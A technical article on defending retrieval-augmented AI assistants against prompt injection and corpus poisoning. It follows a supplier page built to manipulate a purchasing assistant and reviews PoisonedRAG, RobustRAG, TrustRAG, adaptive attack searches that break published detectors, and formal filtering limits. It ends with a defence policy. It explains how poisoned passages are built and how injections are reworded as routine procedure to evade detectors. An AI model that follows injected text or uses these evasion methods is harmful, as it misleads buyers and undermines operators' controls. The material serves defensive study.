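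The answer would still carry its untrusted label, which the application could show to the buyer. But if most answers are untrusted, buyers will learn little from the warning. Costa and colleagues note that the system could instead use only text from trusted sources, though this could make it significantly less useful. The purchasing assistant would then have to choose pumps without reading any supplier's specifications.

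Restricting the quarantined model to short answers doesn't solve the problem either. A yes or no can't contain an instruction, but it can determine which of two suppliers the agent chooses. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the agent books a hotel if its rating is above 4. Anyone who can falsify the rating can control whether the booking goes ahead, even though the agent follows its plan exactly.

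*Utility Under Attack* (2026) explains that a trusted label describes only the channel through which a text arrived. Like a valid signature, the label doesn't make a statement true. If the assistant repeats (c) and tells the buyer that the rival has withdrawn its pump, the code can stop the assistant from cancelling an existing order with the rival, but the buyer can still read the answer and cancel the order.

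## False content that contains no instruction

The claim in (c), that a rival has withdrawn its pump, passes checks for instructions and hidden text because it contains neither. It reads like any true statement, so a system can catch it only by comparing it with other passages or with information the model learned in training.

These defences target (c). Some also weaken (a) and (b), because they limit how much any one page can influence the answer. The defences do nothing about the image link in (e), and they can leave out the ordering address in (d) because no other page confirms it.

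### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, showed how little text corpus poisoning requires. Their attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes passages that meet two conditions:

- **Retrieval:** the passage is similar enough to the question for the search to select it.
- **Generation:** a model that reads only this passage gives the attacker's answer.

A planted passage has to be retrieved and then lead the model to the false answer. On Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia, passages that just repeated the question filled the search results but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. Passages that stated the false answer without being adapted to the search made up about half of the results and succeeded 69% of the time. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one resembling the question and one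 of about 30 words stating the false answer as fact. The attacker needed no access to the corpus, the search model or the answering model.

They added five such passages for each of 100 questions per corpus:

| Corpus | Texts in the corpus | ASR with PaLM 2 | ASR with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 93% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 92% |

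A large corpus offers little protection because a poisoned passage competes only with the few texts that closely match the question. The number of passages planted and retrieved matters more. The system retrieved five passages, the same number the attacker had planted, so between 89% and 100% of the retrieved passages were poisoned.

These results are now out of date, partly because the models date from 2023. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested one poisoned document per question, and the attack still succeeded 24% to 48% of the time with GPT-4o and 70% to 81% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Given these rates, *ADMIT* (2025) goes too far in describing this kind of poisoning as easy to mitigate when the search also finds correct passages.

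### Results on newer models

Later attacks need only one passage per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced two versions. According to *Architecture Matters* (2026), one of them reads like a natural encyclopedia entry.

*DenialRAG* compared five attacks on four cheaper models and four frontier models. All five were less effective on the frontier models, but the decline was uneven. The paper's own single-document attack succeeded 52.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 69.3% on GPT-5.2 and 39.7% on GPT-5.5. *Architecture Matters* cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which systems built on Claude resisted attacks markedly better than others.

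One likely reason for the improvement is that stronger models rely more on their training when a passage contradicts it. This works against a false claim about a well-known fact. It works less well when the passage presents the known answer as outdated, as *DenialRAG* points out, because the training data doesn't show what has changed since. Item (c) is this kind of claim, because the training data may show that the rival sells the pump but can't show whether it stopped last week.

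If an old attack fails on a new system, that may not mean the system is safe. *Confundo* (2026) warns that published attacks can be much weaker in practice than their papers report, which may give practitioners a false sense of security.

### What a majority vote guarantees

Suppose the buyer asks whether the rival still sells its pump, and the assistant answers ten times, once from each of ten passages. Eight answers are yes and two are no. The majority answer is yes, and we can calculate how many passages an attacker would have to replace to change it.

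Replacing one passage can take at most one vote from the leading answer and give at most one to the runner-up. If the leader has *A* votes and the runner-up has *B*, then after *k* replacements the leader has at least *A* − *k* and the runner-up at most *B* + *k*. The leader is certain to win if

*A* − *k* > *B* + *k*, or *A* − *B* > 2*k*

In the example, the lead is 6. Two replacements reduce the vote to 6 against 4 at worst, so the answer stays the same. Three can produce a tie at 5 each, so the answer is no longer guaranteed.

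An operator would use the rule in reverse. If the vote is 8 to 2 and at most two of the ten passages are malicious replacements, the original passages would have given the same answer, because undoing two replacements cuts the lead of 6 by at most 4.

The guarantee depends on the model answering from each passage separately. In an ordinary prompt, which holds all ten passages, one passage can include an instruction to disregard the other nine. When the model reads each passage alone, a passage can affect only one vote, whether it contains a false claim like (c) or a request like (b).

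It also gives each passage a vote, so if chunking splits the supplier's page into four passages that repeat the claim, the supplier gets four votes. Giving each publisher one vote fixes this, provided the operator can tell who published each passage.

### RobustRAG

A simple vote works for multiple-choice questions. With free text, "withdrawn", "discontinued" and "no longer sold" would count as three different answers. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed RobustRAG to combine such answers. Its keyword method has four steps:

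1. Give the model the question and one passage at a time. It answers, or says that it doesn't know.
2. Extract the keywords from each answer, counting each keyword once per answer.
3. Keep the keywords that appear in at least μ answers.
4. Give the model the question and these keywords, without any passages, and let it write the final answer.

The threshold is μ = min(α*n*, β), where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3, so with ten answers a keyword must appear in two. One malicious passage can add only 1 to a keyword's count, so in this case it can bring a word to the threshold only if an honest answer also contains that word.

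A second method suits longer texts. For each token, the software runs the model on each passage separately and adds up the probabilities that the model gives each candidate. No passage can contribute more than 1 to a candidate's total. If the leading candidate isn't far enough ahead, the software uses the token the model would have written without any passages. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, while the keyword method works with any model.

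To certify a result, Xiang and colleagues start with clean passages and a known correct answer. For the keyword method, software lists every set of keywords that an attacker could make the system keep, has the model answer from each set, and records the worst answer. If the attacker controls more than 15 keywords, there are too many sets to try, and the question counts as a failure. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which even the worst answer is correct. The certification holds against an attacker who knows the whole system and can write anything in the malicious passage.

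The table shows results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, ten passages and one malicious passage. Multiple choice used a plain vote, and the other tasks used keywords.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
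| Biographies, score out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

RobustRAG barely lowered scores on short questions, although a sample of 100 questions per dataset is too small to detect a loss of a few points. It lowered scores on biographies by nearly ten points, probably because keywords lose much of what a longer text contains. With another model, Mistral 7B, the second method lost seven points on RealtimeQA. Putting three passages in each group instead of one recovered those points but lowered certified accuracy, because one bad passage then spoils the whole group.

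Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so real attacks may do much less damage than it allows. When Xiang and colleagues planted a poisoned passage in the RealtimeQA test, the attack succeeded 76% of the time against ordinary RAG and 11% of the time against RobustRAG, which still answered 64% of questions correctly. Nobody knows how far a better attack could reduce that accuracy towards the certified 34%. Certification also requires knowing the correct answer, so it can rate a system in advance but can't show whether a particular answer is safe once the system is in use.

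Isolation also works poorly when an answer depends on more than one passage. If the buyer asks which of two pumps uses less power, and each passage describes only one of them, no single passage contains the answer. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones but leave this to future work.

Measurements of RobustRAG's running time differ. Xiang and colleagues measured 1.2 to 3.7 times that of ordinary RAG, while Zhou, Lee and colleagues, using their own set-up, found RobustRAG 11 to 12 times slower.

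### Comparing passages with each other and with the model's memory

Voting fails once malicious passages outnumber useful ones. TrustRAG tries to remove most of the malicious passages first by looking for similarity, since passages written to plant the same answer to the same question tend to resemble each other.

The first stage turns each retrieved passage into a vector, sorts the vectors into two clusters, and treats a tight cluster as suspicious. It then measures how much wording the passages in a cluster share, to avoid discarding good passages grouped with a single bad one. In the second stage, the model writes out relevant information from its training without using the passages. It compares that information with the remaining passages, discards conflicting or irrelevant ones, and judges whether that information or the retrieved text is the better basis for an answer.

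Zhou, Lee and colleagues tested TrustRAG with Llama 3.1 8B at poison rates from 20% (one poisoned document per question) to 100%. On Natural Questions, attacks on RobustRAG succeeded 27% of the time at the lowest rate and 83% at the highest, while attacks on TrustRAG never succeeded more than 9% of the time. TrustRAG took about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

When only one document is poisoned, as on the supplier's page, it forms no cluster, so the first stage alone left the attack success rate at 50%. Adding the second stage reduced it to 9%, which means most of the protection came from the model's memory. The test questions suited this approach, because Llama answered 70% of them correctly without retrieval. Its memory probably contains nothing about an industrial pump maker's current range, which is the kind of information companies use RAG to look up.

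Clustering may also remove honest text. If several distributors reprint a manufacturer's safety notice word for word, the copies are as close together as an attacker's passages.

A more recent method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), looks for agreement geometrically and has a proof of robustness. It forms combinations of retrieved passages, represents each combination as a point, and finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points. It then uses the text of the combination nearest the centre for the answer. A few poisoned passages can't move the centre far as long as most combinations are clean.

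That condition can be stricter than it sounds, because one poisoned passage contaminates every combination that includes it. There are 120 ways to choose three passages from ten. If one of the ten is poisoned, 84 combinations are clean, but if two are poisoned, only 56 are clean, which is less than half.

### Screening before or after the search

All these methods need the search to return enough good passages. Ghadamyari and Habibi tested what happens when it returns hardly any. They took 200 questions from MS MARCO, each with its ten original passages, and had a language model write 20 clickbait pages per question. A keyword-based search chose ten of the 30 candidates for each question, and an 8-billion-parameter model answered from those ten.

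They screened the pages with Kev-4B, the decision model they also used against injected instructions. The useful question here was whether a page was filler or written to mislead.

| Screening | Synthetic share of what the model read | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic pages added | 0% | 84% |
| None | 92% | 28% |
| Top ten only, without replacements | 2.5% | 23% |
| All 30 candidates, before ranking | 0.5% | 83% |

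Screening the top ten removed nearly all the synthetic clickbait pages, but accuracy was still lower than with no screening. The clickbait had taken about nine of the ten places, so removing it left an average of 0.8 documents per question. The original passages were among the 30 candidates, but the search had already discarded them when it chose the top ten. When the detector screened all 30 candidates first, it removed the clickbait before the top ten were chosen, so the original passages could fill those places.

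Where the screening happens matters less when fewer of the candidates are synthetic. When a third were synthetic, accuracy was 44% with no screening, 78% when only the top ten were screened, and 84% when all were screened.

Whether a page is filler doesn't depend on the question, so the system can screen the whole corpus at indexing. If it must screen later, it should keep going down the ranking until it has enough acceptable passages, as SearchInject does.

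This result provides little evidence about (c). Kev scored 96% of the clickbait passages above 0.7, compared with only 1.2% of the original passages, but one model had written all the clickbait from similar prompts, so Kev may have been responding to their shared style. A sober product page with accurate specifications and one false sentence about a rival would probably pass.

### Synthetic pages that don't lower accuracy

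Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, also filled two thirds of a pool with synthetic pages, and accuracy barely changed. With keyword-based search, about 81% of the top ten results were synthetic, but the share of correct answers fell only from 68.2% to 67.7%.

In one study, GPT-5-nano wrote synthetic pages by combining real search results into polished articles, much as a content farm might. These pages were correct 67% of the time, compared with 52% for the originals. Ghadamyari and Habibi conclude that accuracy stays stable only while the synthetic pages remain factual.

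That is probably only part of the explanation, because Ghadamyari and Habibi adapted a second experiment by Yu and colleagues, which used deliberately misleading pages. In the original, accuracy fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%. The misleading pages made up 19% of the top ten, and the answering model cited almost none of them. In Ghadamyari and Habibi's version, they made up 92% of both the retrieved and the cited pages. False pages evidently do damage when they rank well and the answering model relies on them. The two studies used different models to write the pages and to answer the questions, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

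Accuracy stayed stable in Yu and colleagues' first experiment even though almost all the evidence came from rewritten versions of the same few sources. They don't find that stability reassuring, since an operator who measured only accuracy would not have noticed where the evidence came from.

### When the majority is wrong

A vote among passages is useful if most of them are right and their errors are independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of nine passages has a 70% chance of giving the right one. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all nine copied their answer from one source, the majority is right 70% of the time, and the vote is unanimous whether the source is right or wrong.

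Copied errors are common in product data. If a manufacturer misprints a pump's maximum pressure, and eight distributors import the figure into their catalogues before the manufacturer corrects its own page, the vote is 8 to 1 for the wrong pressure. The rule above guarantees only that an answer is stable, so it protects the wrong pressure against three malicious replacements.

An attacker can produce the same pattern on purpose by publishing (c) on several sites that appear unrelated. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), a defence, includes such mutually corroborating documents among its test attacks. Source signatures don't help unless the operator also knows which publishers are independent. Grouping near-identical passages and giving each group one vote keeps the crudest copies from counting more than once, but a language model can reword a claim in seconds, and the reworded copies may not be grouped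 together.

Other facts have only one source. The ordering address in (d) appears only on the supplier's page, so one passage votes for it and the other nine abstain. RobustRAG would accept the address because its threshold falls when most passages give no answer, but it would accept a forged one for the same reason. If the other passages contained different addresses, the threshold would rise to two and the correct address would be dropped. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that when useful passages don't outnumber malicious ones, even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone.

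The hardest case for voting is a single correct passage that contradicts the rest. Suppose the rival actually withdrew its pump this morning and announced it on its own website. Nine older catalogue pages still list the pump, and the model's memory matches them. Voting rejects the announcement 9 to 1, and TrustRAG's second stage may also reject it. Neither method can distinguish the true announcement from (c), because both are single passages claiming that something has changed.

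The rival's announcement and (c) differ in who wrote them. A rule that takes each kind of fact from the party responsible for it would accept the announcement and reject (c), and it would also settle the cases of the ordering address and the corrected pressure. Somebody has to specify the responsible party for each kind of fact, and the rule fails if that party lies or an attacker controls its page. For facts that no rule covers, the assistant can tell the buyer about the disagreement, in this case that one supplier says the rival has withdrawn its pump while the rival's own page still lists it for sale.

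## What happens when attackers adapt to the defence

Most published attack success rates come from a fixed set of attacks that researchers collect before running them against a defence. An adaptive attacker starts with the defence and keeps changing the attack until one version gets through. If the purchasing assistant's detector drops the visible request in (b), the supplier can reword it and wait for the assistant to read the page again.

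With a fixed set of attacks, the attack success rate is usually the share of single attempts that succeed, whereas in an adaptive test it is often the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeds. An attack that works 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, even if the attacker learns nothing from earlier ones.

Fixed sets of attacks also omit some combinations of attack features. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) sorted the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the text is hidden and whether the instruction depends on a condition. Even combined, the benchmarks lacked 13% of the possible pairs of categories.

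In Google's tests of Gemini 2.5, the old attacks worked 18% of the time. When Shi and colleagues ran their TAP attack method against Gemini 2.5 itself, the best attacks worked in 54% of email conversations and 95% of calendar conversations, although the tasks differed from those in the older set.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. They tested ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Their main automated attack on AI agents was a search with four repeating steps:

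1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes eight new versions of an injected instruction.
2. Software plants each version in a tool's output and runs the defended agent.
3. Another model rates how close each version came to success, from 1 to 10.
4. The software stores the best and most varied versions and shows the first model a selection of them for the next round.

Nasr and colleagues allowed the search up to 800 attempts in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. If the defence was a detector, the attacker also received its score and verdict. They assumed the attacker had ample computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much effort it would take.

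The table shows results for two of the four models tested. "Fixed" is AgentDojo's standard attack. The last column gives the median number of attempts before the first success, counting only scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed → adaptive ASR | GPT-5 Mini, fixed → adaptive ASR | Attempts needed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 14 |
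| Repeating the user's request after the data | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 14 |
| ProtectAI's detector | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google's detector) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 46 |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 20 |

When Spotlighting was used with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to resist injections, the fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time and the search succeeded 99% of the time. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate for the model on its own, but the search succeeded against it 96% of the time. Against StruQ, an attack that used reinforcement learning succeeded in every case.

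Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness. Their results on three of the models fit this conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. They expect that a larger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

PIGuard resisted adaptive attacks better than the other detectors, but with it in place, the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. Some of its resistance may therefore come from flagging too much.

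Many of the attacks that passed the detectors were worded as routine company procedure or as a step the assistant had to take before answering. Item (b) is already worded as a routine policy note, so the supplier might get past a detector without having to search for wording that evades it.

Some defences rely on attackers not knowing how they work. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. A search for malicious instructions that evade MELON succeeded 76% of the time on a Llama model when the attacker had no information about the defence. When the attacker had the paper and the code, the search found instructions that take effect only when the agent is not summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

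The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's steps after each submission. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and the best contestant among those who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

Individual submissions succeeded far less often. Against Spotlighting, the success rate ranged from 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.4% on one setting of GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues say contestants beat every challenge, but they list a rate of 0.0% for a few. That would mean fewer than one in 2,000 submissions to those challenges succeeded.

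Nasr and colleagues did not test defences such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before any untrusted text arrives, because most of the chosen attacks were certain to fail against them. Their agent tests measured unwanted tool calls, not biased recommendations.

### Why the Kev gate seemed to hold

Ghadamyari and Habibi got a very different result when they tested the Kev-4B gate against an adaptive attacker. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the injected instructions on 200 pages, up to eight times each, and received the gate's score and the assistant's answer after every attempt. With the gate added to sanitising, normalising and citation prompting, the final attack success rate was 3.5% (7 of 200 pages).

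| | Search by Nasr and colleagues | Test by Ghadamyari and Habibi |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per case | Up to 800 | Up to 8 |
| Model writing the attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Feedback | Detector's score and verdict, agent's output, a rating | Gate's score, assistant's answer |
| Model under attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini and two 70B models | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Goal | A tool call, such as sending an email | Text in the answer, such as a marker or a product promotion |

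Differences in access explain little of the gap, because both attackers could see the detector's score and what the model did. Their different goals probably don't explain it either, since a correct tool call seems harder to obtain than a few words in an answer.

The number of attempts an attacker can make matters much more. Against the four detectors on Gemini, the search needed a median of 21 to 46 attempts, so a limit of eight, which is a single round of that search, would have stopped most of those attacks before they succeeded.

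The attacker was also weak, because its rewritten instructions succeeded less often than the originals. On the same pages, the original instructions succeeded 6.5% of the time with the gate and 14.5% without it, compared with 3.5% and 6.5% for the rewritten ones. Shi and colleagues also found that adapting the attack on Gemini 2.0 lowered its success rate in 8 of 24 combinations of attack and defence. They suspect that the defended model gave the attack's search a poor signal. If so, the lower success rates don't show that the model is secure.

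The gate failed to catch any of the rewritten pages. They all scored below 0.35, and the gate drops a page for containing instructions at 0.5. The attacks mostly failed because the small answering model stopped obeying them. Ghadamyari and Habibi observe that the model stops obeying rewrites that no longer address it. This is an obstacle for attackers, but the results on Gemini suggest that a stronger model will often act on text that reads like routine procedure.

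It isn't clear why the rewritten attacks still did worse with the gate than without it if they all scored so low. The difference is only six pages. The gate may have removed some of the attacks using its separate score for misleading text, or the answers may have varied between runs. The researchers leave stronger rewriters and larger budgets to future work.

### Other adaptive tests

Earlier attacks on defences had similar results to those of Nasr and colleagues. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues attacked eight indirect-injection defences in 2025 and broke all of them, with success rates above 50%.

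*AttriGuard* (2026) reports much better results for a defence that tries to establish what caused each tool call an agent proposes. With 200 attempts per case, adaptive attacks succeeded in 6.56% of cases on Gemini and 9.84% on Llama, while several other defences that had done well against fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive ones. Raising the budget to 500 attempts on Gemini 2.5 didn't increase the success rate. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the sample was probably small, since the percentages match 4 and 6 successes in 61 cases.

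The attacker in the test of MINE knew the algorithm but used one attack designed in advance instead of using feedback to search for others. Phan and colleagues ran the same attack against simpler defences, including two kinds of warning in the prompt. On short texts, 61% of attacks got past one warning and 80% got past the other. On long texts, more than 97% got past each.

Whether a defence appears secure can depend on how many rounds of attack the test includes. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran campaigns of 500 rounds in which a user tried to make a model disclose protected information. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed, so a test that stopped after 200 rounds would have rated them secure. A filter on the model's output prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks, but leaked information is easier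 for a filter to recognise than an unfair recommendation.

### Why the words alone can't settle it

Repeated failures don't prove that every text filter must fail, since someone might build a better one. A separate argument about authority tries to show that no filter that reads only the text can be complete:

1. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who gives it and what the user asked for.
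2. The same words can come from someone with authority or someone without it.
3. A filter that reads only the words must treat both cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong.

Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to an address. The assistant should treat this request as content if the user wants a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user has told it to carry out the document's instructions.

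The first premise is weaker in a system that only answers questions, because its operator can decide that no retrieved passage may ever direct the assistant. Items (a) and (b) are then illegitimate whoever wrote them, and the filter only has to distinguish them from text addressed to the buyer, such as (d). That is still difficult, but the wording often helps. The premise is much stronger when the buyer tells the assistant to order a pump by following the instructions on the supplier's page, because that gives the page some authority.

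The second premise is hard to dispute, because a genuine ordering instruction and a forged one can differ only in the email address, and the forged address can look normal.

The conclusion follows, but it doesn't determine how often a filter will be wrong. Suppose the same sentence appears in 1,000 documents and is illegitimate in 10 of them. Keeping it everywhere causes 10 errors, and dropping it everywhere causes 990. No rule based only on the sentence can make fewer than 10 errors, but 10 may be acceptable for some uses.

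*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends the argument to factual claims. An email may say that the head of department has approved a refund. If this is true, the assistant should process the refund, and if it is false, the email is an attack. An assistant that can't check the claim has the same information in both cases, so any fixed rule will sometimes block a genuine approval or accept a false one.

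One test used 4,200 pairs of work emails written to differ in one clause. In one version the sender claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and in the other the sender merely said that an automatic reply would be fine. Prompt Guard's two generations distinguished the versions with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because neither version contained the explicit attack techniques that Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect. A detector trained on such emails could probably learn to spot a claim of permission, but it still couldn't tell whether the claim was true.

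### What if the filter also has the task and the source?

A filter can read more than the untrusted text. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor that also receives the user's task and the model's response. One of its rules exempts harmless instructions that the task requires, so the monitor should pass (d) but not (b) when the buyer asks how to order.

This solves many cases, but not all. If someone breaks into the supplier's website and replaces the ordering address, the instruction is still necessary to the task and still comes from the same source. Chang and colleagues also point out that trusting a source doesn't authorise every instruction in it. A genuine email from a colleague may still ask for something the colleague has no right to see.

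A model can also fail to use relevant information it has. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, users asked only for a summary, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model replied to 54% of the emails that claimed permission and 50% of the others. The version trained with SecAlign did worse, replying to 88% and 85% respectively, possibly because it was trained to resist familiar attack patterns but not to check what the user had authorised.

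The company can settle whether the address is right by checking its supplier database or phoning the supplier. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that trusted verification can remove the ambiguity. But this verification checks authority, using information that the page itself can't provide. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that even a perfect detector can't show whether an operation requested in a text is authorised.

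### What the formal results prove

Two papers describe mathematical limits on filtering. Both study attempts to stop models from producing harmful material, so their results may not apply directly to retrieved documents.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, begin with Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore can't correctly judge every text that contains a program. The theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it technically doesn't apply to real computers and texts of limited length. It is a useful warning for an assistant that runs code from documents, but has little bearing on documents without code, such as a page about pumps.

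Their other result does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer, such as encryption, and that the user may know how to reverse it. Any innocent-looking answer could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one. If the filter must treat the encoded and plain versions alike, it has to block everything or allow everything.

Glukhov and colleagues state that this proof covers outputs, not inputs. The proof also assumes that the user wants the forbidden answer. In a RAG attack, the user is normally the victim and has no key, although an outside attacker could decode an answer leaked through an image link like (e).

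*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) does address inputs. Its main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which its creator can make quickly but which takes everyone else a set amount of computing to solve. In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and gets 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut, because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Ten squarings give 2^1024, which has the same remainder as 2^4, or 16. Real puzzles use numbers too large to factor and far more squarings.

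The proof then runs as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts an instruction so that the puzzle's solution unlocks it.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt.
3. A specially built model recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction.
4. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle, and can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

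The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It shows that some possible models have no efficient prompt filter, but the model in the purchasing assistant may not be one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have foreshadowed real attacks.

Ball and colleagues' proof can in principle apply to a retrieved passage, because the passage is part of the prompt. But the proof relies on the filter having less computing power than the model, which is less certain in RAG. An operator can scan each passage once, at indexing, with a model as large as the one that answers, or larger, like Ghadamyari and Habibi's biggest judge. Ball and colleagues' other proofs hold against stronger filters, but they require a model built to cooperate with the attacker through a cryptographic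 key, which for a RAG operator would mean a model with a deliberate backdoor.

Sanitisers and other filters that modify text also have a proven limit. If a hidden watermark can survive a certain class of edits, so can a hidden instruction, again for a specially built model. That class may include light rewording, but it is unlikely to include reducing the supplier's page to a form with fields for pressure, flow rate and price, because very little of the original wording survives.

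The authority argument is the more relevant of these limits for retrieved text. It applies to ordinary models, doesn't depend on cryptography, and still holds when the filter is more powerful.

### What an imperfect filter is still worth

Most of the injections researchers have found in real documents are crude, and few attackers seem to have tested theirs against a defence. Despite their results, Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

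Filters also make attackers work harder, though not always much harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46. At that level, computing costs alone won't deter many people, since Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to create a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Lack of feedback may be a bigger obstacle. The supplier can't see the detector's score and usually can't see the buyer's answer. The supplier also has to wait for the company to index the page again after each attempt. If that happens once a week, 46 attempts would take almost a year, and each version gives the company another chance to notice the attack.

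The supplier can avoid the wait by testing attacks on its own copy of the system. Anyone can download Prompt Guard or Kev, and many companies use the same few commercial models to write answers. An attack that works on the copy won't necessarily work on the company's system, because the sanitiser, prompt and thresholds may differ. But the copy is more likely to match if the company publishes those details or keeps all the default settings.

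Combining defences helps if they fail on different attacks. Shi and colleagues' adaptive TAP attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 alone, 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with a warning after the retrieved text, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with the warning. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adding Spotlighting to Meta SecAlign didn't help (the attack success rate was 96% without it and 99% with it), but adding PIGuard reduced the rate to 64%.

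The tolerable failure rate depends on what the assistant can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* accepts a rate of a few percent where only content quality is at stake, but not for irreversible actions, because the attacker can try again. For example, a buyer can question a biased recommendation before ordering, but may not be able to recover a payment.

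## Building a policy for a working RAG system

A policy for a working system sorts documents into classes by who can write to them and sets rules for each class. The sample below is for the purchasing assistant. Its thresholds are starting points that the company would adjust after testing them on its own documents.

| Setting | Purchasing manual | Approved suppliers' pages | Open web, supplier tickets, reviews |
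|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | The purchasing team | Staff of forty vetted suppliers | Anyone |
| Who may read | All employees | All employees | Tickets: purchasing staff; the rest: all employees |
| Parser | Text extractor that keeps tables | Browser engine, so that style rules apply | Same as for suppliers |
| Cleaning | Remove control characters | Remove hidden text, control characters, images and unlisted links; write out email addresses | Same as for suppliers |
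| Detector and threshold | None; a second editor approves each change | Kev-4B on the raw page, 0.5 | Kev-4B on the raw page, 0.35 |
| Action on a flag | – | Quarantine the page and use the last approved copy | Drop it and take the next result |
| Page without a score | – | Hold it | Drop it |
| Label | Trusted; author and date | Untrusted; supplier's name and date | Untrusted; site or account name and date |
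| Permitted consequences | Answers and draft orders | Answers; orders and emails need the buyer's approval | Answers only; kept out of the prompt when drafting an order |

These rules apply to every class:

- The search considers only passages that this buyer may read.
- The chat window loads images only from the company's own image server and shows links only to approved sites.
- Facts about a product come from its maker. The assistant attributes any other claim about it to whoever made the claim.
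- The log records each passage's document, version, hash, detector score and action, and anything the chat window blocked.

Code can enforce the rule about makers when the company stores facts such as availability in database fields. When those facts appear only in ordinary text, the rule is just an instruction that the model might not follow.

The threshold is lower for the open web because other pages usually cover the same subject as a dropped page. At 0.35, the detector dropped more than a quarter of harmless pages that contained instructions, which would be unacceptable for approved suppliers' order forms.

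### The supplier's page under this policy

The result depends on whether the detector flags the page.

| Item | If the detector flags the page | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Hidden sentence | A reviewer sees it, and cleaning removes it | Cleaning removes it |
| (b) Visible request | The reviewer can delete it | It enters the prompt and may sway the recommendation, but can't place an order |
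| (c) False claim about the rival | It stays unless the reviewer checks it | The assistant may repeat it as the supplier's claim, or correct it from the rival's page |
| (d) Ordering instruction | The buyer can use it once the reviewer releases the page | The buyer can use it after approving the address |
| (e) Image link | Cleaning removes it | Cleaning removes it, and the chat window blocks any new one |

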